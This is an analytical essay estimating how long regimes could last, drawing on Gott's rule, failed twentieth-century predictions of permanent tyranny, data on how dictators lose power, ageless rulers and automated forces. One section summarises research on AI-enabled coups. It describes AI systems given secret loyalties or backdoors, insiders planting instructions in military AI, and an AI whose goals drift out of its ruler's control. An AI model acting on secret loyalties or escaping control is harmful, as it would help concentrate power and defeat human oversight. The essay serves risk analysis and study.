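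Gott tested the rule on the 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993. For each leader, the 95 percent interval for remaining time in office ran from 1/39 to 39 times the time already served. The intervals were right for 295 leaders and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.6 percent. The remaining case was undecided because that leader was still in office.

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks tests like this prove very little. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that if you sample things without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives. But that is true however lifetimes are distributed, and it doesn't tell you what to expect once you know a particular thing's age. For that you need the survival function S, and the correct formula is

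P(at least t more years, given age T) = S(T + t)/S(T).

This agrees with Gott's rule only if S is proportional to 1/T, meaning that half of the things that reach any given age also reach double that age. An exponential S gives the memoryless result instead. Caves concludes that the rule is appropriate only when a forecaster can't identify any relevant time scale, such as a normal human lifespan.

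To challenge Gott's rule, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that were over ten years old. The rule gave each dog a 50 percent chance of reaching twice its age, and Caves offered two-to-one odds that it wouldn't. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008. Gott replied that the rule works for a random dog, but that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. That reply seems to rule out applying the rule to the Catholic Church, which people choose as an example because it is so old.

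Gott also warns against using the rule at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. A forecast made at the founding of the first AGI-backed regime would have the same problem. Both men prefer real data on lifetimes where they exist, and for young empires such data contradict the rule. The rule gives a ten-year-old empire a 50 percent chance of reaching twenty, while Ciliberti's curve gives it 97 percent. The rule may do better for very old empires. If the doubtful dates of Elam and the Pandyan dynasty are right, two of the few empires that lasted a thousand years went on to last about two thousand, a share closer to Gott's 50 percent than to the exponential curve's 3.5 percent.

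### How far apart the estimates are

Each row below is an outside view of the same future regime. The rows differ in the class of past cases or in what the forecaster assumes already exists.

| The regime treated as | 1,000 more years | 10,000 more years |
|---|---|---|
| An emperor's reign, with a half-life of 10 years | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 10³⁰¹ |
| An empire, with a constant hazard | 3.5% | 3 in 10¹⁵ |
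| A one-year-old regime, by Gott's rule | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| A 300-year-old regime, by Gott's rule | 23% | 2.9% |
| The continuation of a 2,000-year-old tradition, by Gott's rule | 67% | 17% |

These rows don't give a single estimate, even for a thousand years. The last row is open to criticism because it uses a survivor chosen for its age, and the first because it is a poor match for any regime that can replace its ruler. Even without those two rows, the estimates for 10,000 years differ by a factor of about ten trillion.

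A forecaster who is unsure which curve is right can average them, and the average depends mostly on the curve that gives the higher chance of survival. Suppose the forecaster gives Gott's rule a 10 percent chance of being right about a 300-year-old regime, and gives the exponential curve, which assumes a constant hazard, 90 percent. The forecaster should then put the regime's chance of lasting another 10,000 years at about 0.3 percent, and its chance of lasting another million at about 1 in 33,000. These odds are low but far higher than the exponential curve alone gives, and only someone almost certain that the hazard is constant could justify a figure near zero.

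## Earlier predictions that tyranny had become permanent

A forecaster can also use past arguments, rather than past regimes, as the reference class. The claim that AI will remove the old causes of collapse resembles several twentieth-century claims that some new means of control had made tyranny permanent. If those claims were usually wrong, forecasters have a reason to doubt the latest one even if they can't find a flaw in it.

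### Radio, censorship and the secret police

In June 1938 George Orwell reviewed *Assignment in Utopia*, a memoir by Eugene Lyons, an American journalist who had become disillusioned with the Soviet Union while working in Moscow. Orwell wrote that people had overthrown or at least resisted every earlier tyranny because human nature desired liberty. But he wasn't sure that human nature was constant, and thought a state might produce people who didn't want liberty, much as farmers had bred cows without horns. He added that the Inquisition had failed, but it had lacked a modern state's radio, press censorship, standardised education and secret police.

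Seven months later Orwell reviewed *Power* (1938), in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell had used the record argument. *Review of Russell's Power* (Orwell, 1939) reports Russell's point that all tyrannies had collapsed sooner or later, and that he saw no reason to think Hitler's would be more permanent. Russell thought they collapsed because dictators depend on organised lying, which puts their followers at a disadvantage against people who know the facts. Orwell replied that a ruling caste could deceive its followers without deceiving itself.

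Hitler's regime fell in 1945, as Russell forecast, but it took an enormous war. Orwell was more worried that nothing inside such a regime would bring it down. In *Looking Back on the Spanish War*, written in 1942, he asks why evil should always defeat itself in the long run, and whether any modern industrial state had ever collapsed without a foreign army conquering it. The Soviet Union did so in 1991.

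But Orwell thought nobody could foresee the end of these dictatorships, which is weaker than thinking they would never end, so neither review is really a prediction.

### The atomic bomb

Orwell went further in October 1945 in *You and the Atom Bomb*, which proposes a general rule that expensive weapons favour despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. Workshops almost anywhere could make the muskets that had helped the American and French revolutions succeed, but only three or four countries could afford to make an atomic bomb. He therefore expected two or three super-states, unable to conquer one another, to go on ruling the world between them. He thought the bomb might rob their subjects of all power to revolt, and that the result could be an epoch "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

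Some of this was accurate. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the two superpowers never used theirs on each other. But weaker peoples kept rebelling. Algeria won its independence in 1962, two years after France tested its own bomb, and Afghan rebels outlasted the Soviet army in the 1980s. The Soviet Union then broke up with more than 20,000 warheads in its arsenal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013), Orwell was no more farsighted than anyone else about the possible collapse of a super-state. The bomb probably protected the Soviet regime from invasion, but it did not stop the regime from collapsing for other reasons.

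Orwell changed his mind within seven months. In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, published in May 1946, he predicted that the Russian regime would either democratise or perish, because slavery was no longer a stable basis for society. His reasoning was now closer to Russell's. Hitler had attacked the Soviet Union while Britain was still undefeated and America was preparing to fight, and Orwell thought such large mistakes were most likely where public opinion had no power.

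The essay's target, the American writer James Burnham, had argued in *The Managerial Revolution* that a class of managers, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers was taking over everywhere and would rule through three super-states. Orwell compared Burnham's wartime predictions with the news at the time he made them:

| When Burnham was writing | What was happening | What Burnham predicted |
|---|---|---|
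| 1940 | Germany had overrun much of Europe | Germany would win the war |
| Late 1941 | German troops were in the suburbs of Moscow | The Soviet Union would split in two |
| Early 1944 | The Soviet Union and Japan had just concluded a treaty | The Soviet Union would help Japan avoid total defeat |
| Winter 1944–45 | Soviet armies were advancing through eastern Europe | The Soviet Union would conquer all of Eurasia |

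All four predictions failed, and each assumed that whatever was happening would continue. Orwell blamed the worship of power, which makes whoever is winning look invincible. He conceded that Burnham's mistakes didn't disprove his theory but only suggested why he believed it. An argument about AI could likewise be sound even if its supporters are too impressed by the latest systems. Orwell also attacked Burnham for reasoning that a free and equal society could never exist because none ever had. The same reasoning would have ruled out aeroplanes in 1900. This objection also applies to the record argument, which infers from the fall of past regimes that future ones will fall too.

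Orwell's most famous picture of permanent tyranny, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), doesn't belong in a list of forecasts. *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 1*, a post on the economics site Econlib, says he almost surely didn't mean to predict the novel's precise geopolitics. The blog post *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* warns against treating a brilliant novel as a source of predictions, and notes that Orwell wrongly expected Britain's pre-war democracy not to survive the war.

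### Russell's scientific dictatorship

In *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), Russell expected physiology and psychology to give governments far more power over the mind than any dictator had yet held. He predicted that diet, injections and instruction from an early age would produce the character and beliefs the authorities wanted, until serious criticism of those in power became psychologically impossible. Earlier governments had also tried to make citizens obedient through schooling. Russell joked that the supposedly best system of its day had produced Karl Marx, but he thought a scientific dictatorship was unlikely to have such failures.

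Of all these arguments, this one is the most like the argument about AI, because in both a technology would remove a cause of past failures. Yet Russell didn't think dictatorship would be a lasting form of scientific society unless it became worldwide. In a later essay, which the Portal Site for Russellian in Japan reproduces, he described the world as marching towards Orwell's nightmares so gradually that people hadn't noticed.

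No government has acquired the techniques Russell described. The Soviet Union had to rely on ordinary schools and propaganda, and its schools educated Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, the two politicians most responsible for how it ended. There has also never been a world dictatorship, so Russell's claim about what would last remains untested.

### Communism and the record in 1979

*Dictatorships and Double Standards* (Kirkpatrick, 1979) was similarly pessimistic, but its argument did not rest on new technology. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a political scientist who later became Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, observed that right-wing autocracies sometimes evolved into democracies but that no communist society ever had. Her explanation was that many traditional autocrats allow limited opposition, which can grow, while communist regimes claim authority over the whole life of a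 society. She never called communist rule permanent, but wrote that the century's history gave "no grounds for expecting that radical totalitarian regimes will transform themselves".

Between 1989 and 1991, one-party communist rule ended in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria, Romania, Mongolia and the Soviet Union. In Nicaragua the Sandinistas, whom Kirkpatrick had described as skilful at consolidating power, lost an election in 1990 and left office. That year she published the book *The Withering Away of the Totalitarian State... and Other Surprises*.

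Kirkpatrick's comparisons between countries did much better. She thought democratisation far more likely in Brazil, Argentina and Chile than in Cuba, in Taiwan than in China, and in South Korea than in North Korea. By the end of the 1990s, all five of the countries she favoured were democracies, while the three communist regimes were still in power. Those regimes have now outlasted the Soviet Union by more than thirty years. She was less successful in rating Zaire's prospects above Angola's, since the rebels who overthrew Zaire's dictator in 1997 did not bring democracy.

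Kirkpatrick was right that no communist government had given way to democracy by 1979, but that record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Counting each country separately, these governments had ruled for roughly 500 years in total. Even if each had had a 0.6 percent chance of ending this way every year, there would have been a 5 percent chance that none did. At that rate, the fifteen or so regimes of 1979 should have produced only about 0.3 endings in any three-year period, but there were at least eight from 1989 to 1991. So the annual chance must have jumped, and the regimes can't have been independent cases. Several of them relied on the Soviet army, which had crushed a revolt in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968, until Gorbachev stopped providing that protection. According to a reply in another Econlib discussion of Orwell's novel, even the Baltic republics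 showed little sign of resistance until Gorbachev let the eastern European satellites go.

### Why nobody saw 1989 coming

A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5 percent said yes, and 76 percent said it had surprised them completely. The economist Timur Kuran cites this survey in *Now Out of Never* (1991) and explains the surprise by what he calls preference falsification. People who hate a regime often pretend to support it because open opposition is dangerous. Each has a threshold, the share of the population that must openly oppose the regime before they will join in.

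Kuran gives the example of a society of ten people with these thresholds, in percent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100.

The first person protests whatever anyone else does, which brings public opposition to 10 percent. That is too little for anyone else to join, so the regime looks secure. Now suppose a small event lowers the second person's threshold from 20 percent to 10. The second person joins, which raises opposition to 20 percent and brings in the third. The third brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. If the third person's threshold had been 30 percent, the protest would have stopped at two people.

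From outside, these societies look identical until the protest starts, because people hide their thresholds. Rulers, their secret police and revolutionaries have the same difficulty telling them apart as foreign experts do. Kuran recalls that Lenin, weeks before the Russian Revolution of February 1917, doubted that he would live to see it. After a regime collapses, people reveal grievances they had been hiding, and the collapse comes to look inevitable.

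If Kuran is right, a lack of public protest is poor evidence that a regime is stable, and the writers who thought communism immovable were relying mostly on that evidence. But the theory doesn't imply that every quiet dictatorship is about to fall. A society looks just as calm when nearly everyone would protest only if everyone else already had. Governments can also use force to make people more reluctant to join protests, as China's did when its army shot protesters in June 1989. The crowds in Leipzig and Prague grew partly because troops there didn't shoot.

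### How much the failures count

Very few of these predictions were confident claims that a new technology had made tyranny permanent. Orwell raised doubts in 1938 and 1939 and hedged in 1945, Russell attached a condition that nobody has met, and Kirkpatrick argued from history. Burnham was confident, but he based his prediction on the rise of a managerial class rather than a new technology. There are therefore fewer past false predictions to argue from than the fame of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* might suggest.

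The record of such predictions is also biased, because a claim that a regime is permanent can be proved false within a decade but can never be proved true. Every settled case is therefore bound to be a failure. The regimes in China, North Korea, Cuba, Vietnam and Laos should count as censored observations, like the Catholic Church, because we know only how long they have lasted so far.

Suppose we set these problems aside and count all four writers as having failed. Laplace's rule of succession, which begins by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, estimates the chance that the next claim is right as

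(successes + 1)/(cases + 2).

With no correct predictions in four cases, the probability is 1 in 6. If we count the four as a single failure, because the end of Soviet communism was the main evidence against them, it is 1 in 3. The starting assumption favors claims of permanence, so I wouldn't use either number as an estimate for AI. But a handful of failures clearly can't push the probability close to zero.

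People also chose these examples with hindsight. If the Soviet Union were still standing, Orwell's 1938 review would look prophetic. Predictions of collapse have a poor record too. In 1992 the journalist Andres Oppenheimer published *Castro's Final Hour*, but Fidel Castro stayed in power until illness forced him aside in 2006. Repeated failures can also mislead people into dismissing a prediction that later comes true. In 1946 Orwell wrote that events had always falsified prophecies of a Russian return to capitalism, and that it seemed further off than ever, but it happened 45 years later.

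The failed predictions are most useful as evidence that lists of what could bring down a regime can be incomplete. Nuclear weapons deterred invaders and censorship hid dissent, but the Soviet Union still fell apart. The claim that AI would prevent every cause of collapse is a stronger version of one that has been wrong before, so anyone making it should be less confident.

However, the older means of control all needed many people to operate them. By 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers, in a country of 16 million. Those people had private opinions and thresholds too. If machines did the watching and the policing, a regime would depend on far fewer people, and the failure of radio and secret police to keep earlier regimes in power would be weaker evidence about its prospects. It might still have rivals at the top, though. One criticism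 in the Econlib discussion is that Orwell "grossly underrated" factional conflict inside the ruling party, and the Communist Party's own general secretary began the reforms that ended Soviet rule.

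## How dictators lose power, and what ageless rulers or automated forces would change

Dictators have usually had more to fear from their colleagues than from the public. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) counted 303 dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as generals and ministers removed 205 of them (68 percent), and popular uprisings removed 32 (11 percent). The others stepped down under public pressure, were assassinated or lost power to a foreign government.

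Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could remove two causes of instability, the death of rulers and rebellion from within. Data on individual dictators give some idea of how much difference removing each one would make.

### How the danger changes over a reign

Svolik's count leaves out dictators who died of natural causes or left office under their regime's own rules. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) includes these exits and sorts leaders by the size of their "winning coalition", the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. Of the leaders with the smallest coalitions, 46 percent lost power by irregular means such as a coup or revolution, and 24 percent left under the regular rules. Foreign powers removed 8 percent, and 13 percent died in office, which makes death a fairly minor cause on these figures.

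Death in office matters much more for rulers who last. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, studied 181 authoritarian leaders, excluding monarchs, who were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Among those who ruled for 20 years or more, 31 percent died in office, 24 percent were removed by revolts and only 10 percent by coups. Of the long-serving leaders who had also concentrated power in their own hands, 40 percent died in office, as did 50 percent of those in this group aged 65 or over. Few dictators last 20 years, so these percentages are based on few cases, but the pattern agrees with Svolik's finding that insiders are less likely to remove a ruler the longer he has been in office.

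In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup also reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup attributes this mainly to dictators living longer and becoming harder to remove. Ageing may therefore account for a larger share of exits in future than it did in the post-war data.

### Sandberg's ageless dictators

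Some rulers seem interested in living for ever. *To them, ageing is a technical problem* (Krotoski, 2025) recounts that in September 2025 a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about it. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already tried to estimate how much longer dictators would rule if they stopped ageing. In *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that authoritarian rulers held power for about 12 years on average and would have held it for about four years longer without ageing. The economist Bryan Caplan made a much more alarming estimate, giving an ageless Stalin an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia.

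Sandberg used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for working out how some characteristic affects the risk of an event. In its simplest form, for a ruler of age a who has been in power for t years, the hazard is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βa).

The baseline hazard, h₀(t), is the part of the risk that depends only on time in power, and it can have any shape. The number β sets how much each extra year of age multiplies the risk. To estimate β, a researcher compares the age of each ruler who fell after, say, six years with the ages of all the others who had lasted that long. If the rulers who fall tend to be older, β is positive. The researcher can then hold each ruler's age fixed, recalculate the chances of staying in power each year, and see how much longer the average reign becomes.

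In Sandberg's account, a dictator's risk of losing power is high at first, because new dictators have many enemies. It falls as the dictator gets rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Few dictators die of natural causes in office, and most are brought down by the powerful people around them, who may get tired of waiting. If the yearly risk is constant and removing ageing lengthens the average rule from 12 to 16 years, the risk drops from 8.3 percent to 6.25 percent, so ageing would account for a quarter of it. That is more than the 13 percent who died in office in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, but it seems plausible because old age can also provoke a coup.

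But the estimate is hard to check further. Sandberg called it "a little statistical model" that he had been playing around with, and no full version seems to have appeared. The podcast's reading list includes no paper on the model, and the interview gives neither the sample nor the value of β. The number has spread anyway. A commenter on *Forever Leaders* (Howard, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, presented the four years as data, linking to another forum thread that merely quotes the podcast.

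The 12-year average depends on which leaders are counted. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found an average of only about five years for leaders with the smallest coalitions. They also consider the Cox model poorly suited to comparing democracies with autocracies, because it assumes that the baseline risk of removal changes over time in the same way in both. In their data, that risk stays nearly constant for democratic leaders but falls sharply for autocrats the longer they hold office. Sandberg's database also included democratic leaders, so the assumption could have distorted his result if he fitted both groups together. The distortion might be small, though, because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found much the same effects of ill health when they ran Cox models as a check.

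### The ruler who never leaves

An average of four extra years could also include a few reigns that would last for centuries. In the 2022 forum post *Against immortality?*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt raised the danger of immortal dictators, and a reader replied with Sandberg's estimate. Cotton-Barratt found it only somewhat reassuring, because the worry was about the rare, extremely long reigns. Cotton-Barratt suggested that perhaps 2 percent of dictators would work out how to keep firm control of their country for a thousand years or more, and doubted that the data were rich enough to reveal them.

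This seems right. Two percent of Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's 181 leaders would be about four people. They would have died of old age before anyone could find out how long they might have lasted, and in the data they would look like any other dictator who died in office. Kim Il-sung ruled North Korea for 46 years until his death in 1994, and we can't tell from the length of his reign whether he would have lasted another ten years or another thousand.

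A few very long reigns would also raise the average a great deal. If 98 percent of ageless dictators ruled for 16 years on average and 2 percent for 1,000, the overall mean would be about 36 years, although the typical reign would barely change. If each new dictator had a 2 percent chance of ruling for 1,000 years, a country that always had a dictator would wait about 800 years on average before one of these long-ruling dictators took power.

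But Cotton-Barratt offered the 2 percent only as an example, and the known causes of exit give it little support. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that dictators over 65 who had governed for at least 20 years ended up ruling for a median of 30 years. If such a ruler has an even chance of lasting another ten years, and ending ageing would halve the yearly risk of losing power, then at that constant risk the ruler would have an even chance of lasting another 20 years but only about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of lasting another thousand. To last that long, a dictator would have to be much more secure than the average long-serving ruler, or become steadily more secure over time.

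Evidence is mixed on whether dictators become safer the longer they rule. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith fit a Weibull model, in which the hazard of removal is proportional to t raised to the power p − 1, where t is time in office. The hazard is constant if p is 1 and falls over time if p is below 1. For leaders with the smallest coalitions, they estimate p at about 0.5, so the risk of domestic removal after ten years is only about a third of the risk after one. This resembles the early part of MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". However, the fall is mostly in removals under the regime's own rules. For coups, revolutions and other irregular removals, p is about 0.9, which is hard to distinguish from a constant hazard, so an ageless dictator might remain at risk of being overthrown however long they ruled.

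Even where the risk of losing power falls over time, individual rulers may not be getting safer. Weak dictators fall early, so those still in power after ten years are disproportionately strong, and the average risk drops even if no ruler's own risk changes. Cotton-Barratt's hypothesis predicts this kind of sorting, but we would also see it if the strongest dictators could last for sixty years and no longer.

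In the same thread, Matt Brooks argued that a cure for ageing would also preserve great scientists and reformers, who would outnumber the dictators and cooperate better. He added that an ageless tyrant could still be killed, and would face plotters at home and opposition from most of the world. Cotton-Barratt answered that dictators might kill the people who threatened them, and that a ruler who had already conquered the world would face no outside coalition. Brooks's argument is fairly strong against a single ageless dictator among many states, but it depends on other governments staying free and powerful.

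### When the ruler dies and the regime survives

Ending ageing matters less because regimes usually survive the death of their rulers. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor summarise their study of all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012.

| | After a death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
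| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

Only about ten of the 79 regimes had fallen by the year after their dictator died. A new dictatorship replaced most of those, and roughly three became democracies. Among highly personal regimes, which had no strong party or military behind the ruler, 22 percent collapsed, compared with 6 percent of the more institutionalised ones. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor argue that most regimes stay calm because the people around the dictator had chosen to support him and have good reason to agree quickly on a successor who will protect their privileges. When President Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016 after 25 years in power, his prime minister took over with little trouble, though the constitution had named someone else.

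Comparing natural deaths with other ways dictators lose power exaggerates how stabilising a natural death is, because a coup or revolt usually happens when a regime is already in difficulty, and sometimes it is by definition the end of the regime. Still, the figures are strong evidence against the idea that dictatorships fall because dictators die.

They also mean that base rates for rulers are a poor substitute for base rates for regimes. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) find that treating every change of leader as a change of regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent. If Sandberg's rulers averaged 12 years in power, their regimes may have averaged about 24.

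The 87 percent figure doesn't capture changes of direction under the same regime. The Chinese Communist Party stayed in power when Mao died in 1976, so his death counts as continuity, but within a few years his successors had abandoned much of what he stood for. Khrushchev likewise relaxed Stalin's terror without ending one-party rule. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression tends to ease in the five years after an authoritarian leader goes, especially one who had ruled for 20 years or more. An ageless Mao might have kept his policies in place much longer, even if he added little to the life of the regime. The effect on policies would matter more to MacAskill, who cares more about whether values persist than whether regimes do.

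### Soldiers who didn't shoot

Rulers who avoid a coup can still fall if their forces won't protect them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might slowly lose influence to AI, points out that a government can't antagonise its police and soldiers too much, because they can overthrow it or let others do so.

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The government had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many marchers expected a massacre. Some militiamen stayed away. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm, the leadership in Berlin gave no clear order to attack, and the commanders in Leipzig let the march go ahead. The regime failed to stop it mainly because nobody higher up wanted to take responsibility for ordering an attack, though people often remember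 it as a case of troops refusing to fire.

In August 1991, Communist hardliners confined Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a crowd around it. The hardliners planned to have Alpha, an elite KGB unit, storm the building, but its officers refused outright. Several army commanders also held back, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

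Refusing orders checks a dictator only when enough people refuse at about the same time. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and the 38th Army went in under other officers and opened fire. Security forces also obeyed in Uzbekistan in 2005 and in Guinea in 2007, and in both countries the dictator ruled until he died. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that the main thing these two cases shared with others in which long-serving rulers died in office was agreement among the elite about using repression. When rulers were ousted, by contrast, there were signs beforehand that senior figures were defecting.

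### Armies without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this check. Even a dictator today relies on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and all of them can refuse. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader would no longer need their cooperation. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They identify three dangers: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally, someone could build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters, and think established democracies would also be at risk.

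On this account, what happened in Leipzig and Moscow could not happen again. A drone has no relatives in the crowd and no fear of prosecution if the regime falls. A plotter would also not need to persuade thousands of people to act together, which is where many coups fail. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that a country's military power would no longer depend on the size of its population, so elites would have less reason to keep ordinary people content.

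Replacing soldiers with automated forces doesn't necessarily make a ruler safe, partly because the ruler then depends on somebody else. Dictators have always needed armed forces and feared them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian governments could lose control of AI, argues that AI changes this problem by making the state more capable while leaving its leader dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. The dangerous insider might then be an engineer with access to the command system instead of a general.

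Dictators often protect themselves from coups by keeping several rival forces, and a ruler with AI could try something similar with systems from separate suppliers. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* accepts that this could help, but only if no single coalition can disable every means of regaining control.

An enemy could also seize an automated army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists political subversion, backdoors, instructions planted by insiders and cyber-warfare as ways to take over military AI systems. A successful cyber-attack is especially attractive because it gives the attacker control of the victim's forces. The hardliners' tanks in Moscow were useless without crews who would follow orders, but a plotter who captured an automated army's command system would control the whole army at once. Coups could become rarer because fewer people could attempt one, or more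 common because a successful one would need fewer participants.

Another objection, from a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, is that whoever seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the system has its own goals, or later acquires them through value drift, the would-be dictator may have removed the only people who could have stopped it. A cautious ruler would therefore have a reason not to automate everything, though a ruler who expected to lose power anyway might take the chance.

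Developers could also build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, and Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt rules to ensure this. A well-designed military AI might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than frightened conscripts do. But a dictator who already controls the state could order engineers to remove the restriction, so this safeguard protects a democracy much better than it weakens an established dictatorship.

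These objections seem to weaken the claim that a ruler would be permanently safe from insiders more than the claim that the public would lose its influence. A struggle over who commands the machines could still bring down a ruler, but it would not give the public the power that protesters had in Leipzig, because the winner would need the public's consent no more than the loser did.

### How much of the hazard would have to go

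Suppose several causes can end a reign, and that each has its own constant hazard and operates independently of the rest. The total hazard is then their sum,

h = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ,

and the mean lifetime is 1/h. If AI removes a share f of the total and adds nothing new,

new mean = old mean/(1 − f).

Svolik attributes roughly two thirds of dictators' forced exits to insiders. Removing two thirds of the hazard would triple mean tenure, from 12 years to 36, which is about what a dictator would gain by becoming completely safe from coups. This estimate is generous because Svolik's count excludes natural deaths and constitutional exits. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data for the smallest coalitions, natural deaths and all irregular removals, including revolutions, account for about 65 percent of exits, so eliminating both would give nearly the same result.

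The second column below starts from Sandberg's average for rulers, and the third from the mean lifetime of Ciliberti's empires.

| Share of hazard removed | Mean for a ruler | Mean for an empire |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 298 years |
| One quarter | 16 years | 397 years |
| Two thirds | 36 years | 894 years |
| 90% | 120 years | 2,980 years |
| 99% | 1,200 years | 29,800 years |
| 99.97% | 40,000 years | About 1 million years |

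Reducing the hazard lengthens a regime's expected life only modestly until almost all of the hazard is gone. AI would have to remove about 70 percent of an empire's old hazard, or almost 99 percent of a ruler's, to raise the mean lifetime to a thousand years. Raising an empire's mean lifetime to a million years would require removing all but about 0.03 percent of the hazard, and even then the empire would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting that long.

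The evidence suggests that the risks to a ruler aren't independent, and that escaping one can reduce the others. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that in the year of a leader's natural death, the risk of domestic removal is about 2.5 times higher than for a healthy leader, and nearly four times higher if the illness is chronic. Supporters stay loyal because they expect future rewards, and a dying leader can't provide them. The Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 were both chronically ill when their supporters let protesters succeed. A cure for ageing would therefore prevent some coups and revolutions as well as natural deaths, so counting only the deaths would understate its effect.

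But ageing may also prevent some rebellions. *Alternation through Death*, a study of 160 countries from 1960 to 2008, finds that violent rebellion becomes less likely as a dictator gets older, but finds no such effect in democracies. The proposed reason is that opponents of an old dictator can wait for the dictator to die. If the dictator were never going to die, they would not have that reason to wait. This is consistent with the finding about sick leaders, since old rulers could face fewer rebellions but be worse at surviving them. We can't tell from data on past exits how these effects would balance, because each ruler leaves office only once and nobody sees what would have happened if they had stayed.

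The formula also requires that AI add no new way to lose power, which is doubtful because someone could capture an automated army. Suppose AI removed 99.97 percent of an empire's old hazard, but each year there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone would capture its automated forces and end the regime. The mean lifetime would then be just under 1,000 years, not a million. Removing the rest of the old hazard would barely lengthen it, because nearly all the remaining risk would come from the automated forces.

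## Dictatorships since the spread of digital surveillance

No dictator has a fully automated army yet, but many have used digital surveillance for about twenty years. If such tools make dictatorships last longer, the effect should be starting to show in the data. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, think it already does. They report that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years since then, and they attribute much of the increase to digital technology. If they are right, twentieth-century base rates for how long dictatorships last are already out of date.

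### Lifetimes and ages

The article doesn't specify whether this average describes how long regimes had lasted when they ended or how old the regimes in power are now. The same three political scientists, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, give start and end years in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020) for almost 90 dictatorships that held power at some point between 2000 and 2017. The 36 that ended had lasted a median of 10 or 11 years, about the same as the supposedly outdated figure. The 52 still in power in 2017 had a median age of about 30. The median for both groups together is about 26, so the 25-year figure probably includes regimes that haven't ended.

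The difference matters because the regimes in power at any one time are mostly long-lived ones. If half of all new dictatorships lasted two years and the other half lasted 40, about 95 percent of those in power on a given day would be 40-year ones. Ages also depend on when regimes began, and many of today's dictatorships date from decolonisation or the break-up of the Soviet Union. These regimes get older each year even if their risk of falling never changes.

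The yearly rate of collapse is a better measure. Frantz and colleagues count 41 collapses from 2001 to 2017, excluding foreign invasions, or 3.8 percent of dictatorships a year. That implies a mean lifetime of about 26 years. For 1946 to 2000 they count 198 collapses, an average of 3.6 a year. If about 70 dictatorships were in power at a time, which is roughly right, the rate was about 5 percent and the mean lifetime about 20 years. The mean would be ten years only if an average of 36 dictatorships had been in power. Dictatorships therefore seem to have become more durable, but by about a third, much less than the jump from ten years to 25 suggests.

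### Fewer coups

The two works also report how dictatorships fell, and these figures suggest a reason for the change.

| Dictatorships that fell per year | 1946–2000 | 2000–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| To coups | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| To protests | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| In other ways, including elections | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Total | 3.6 | 2.4 |

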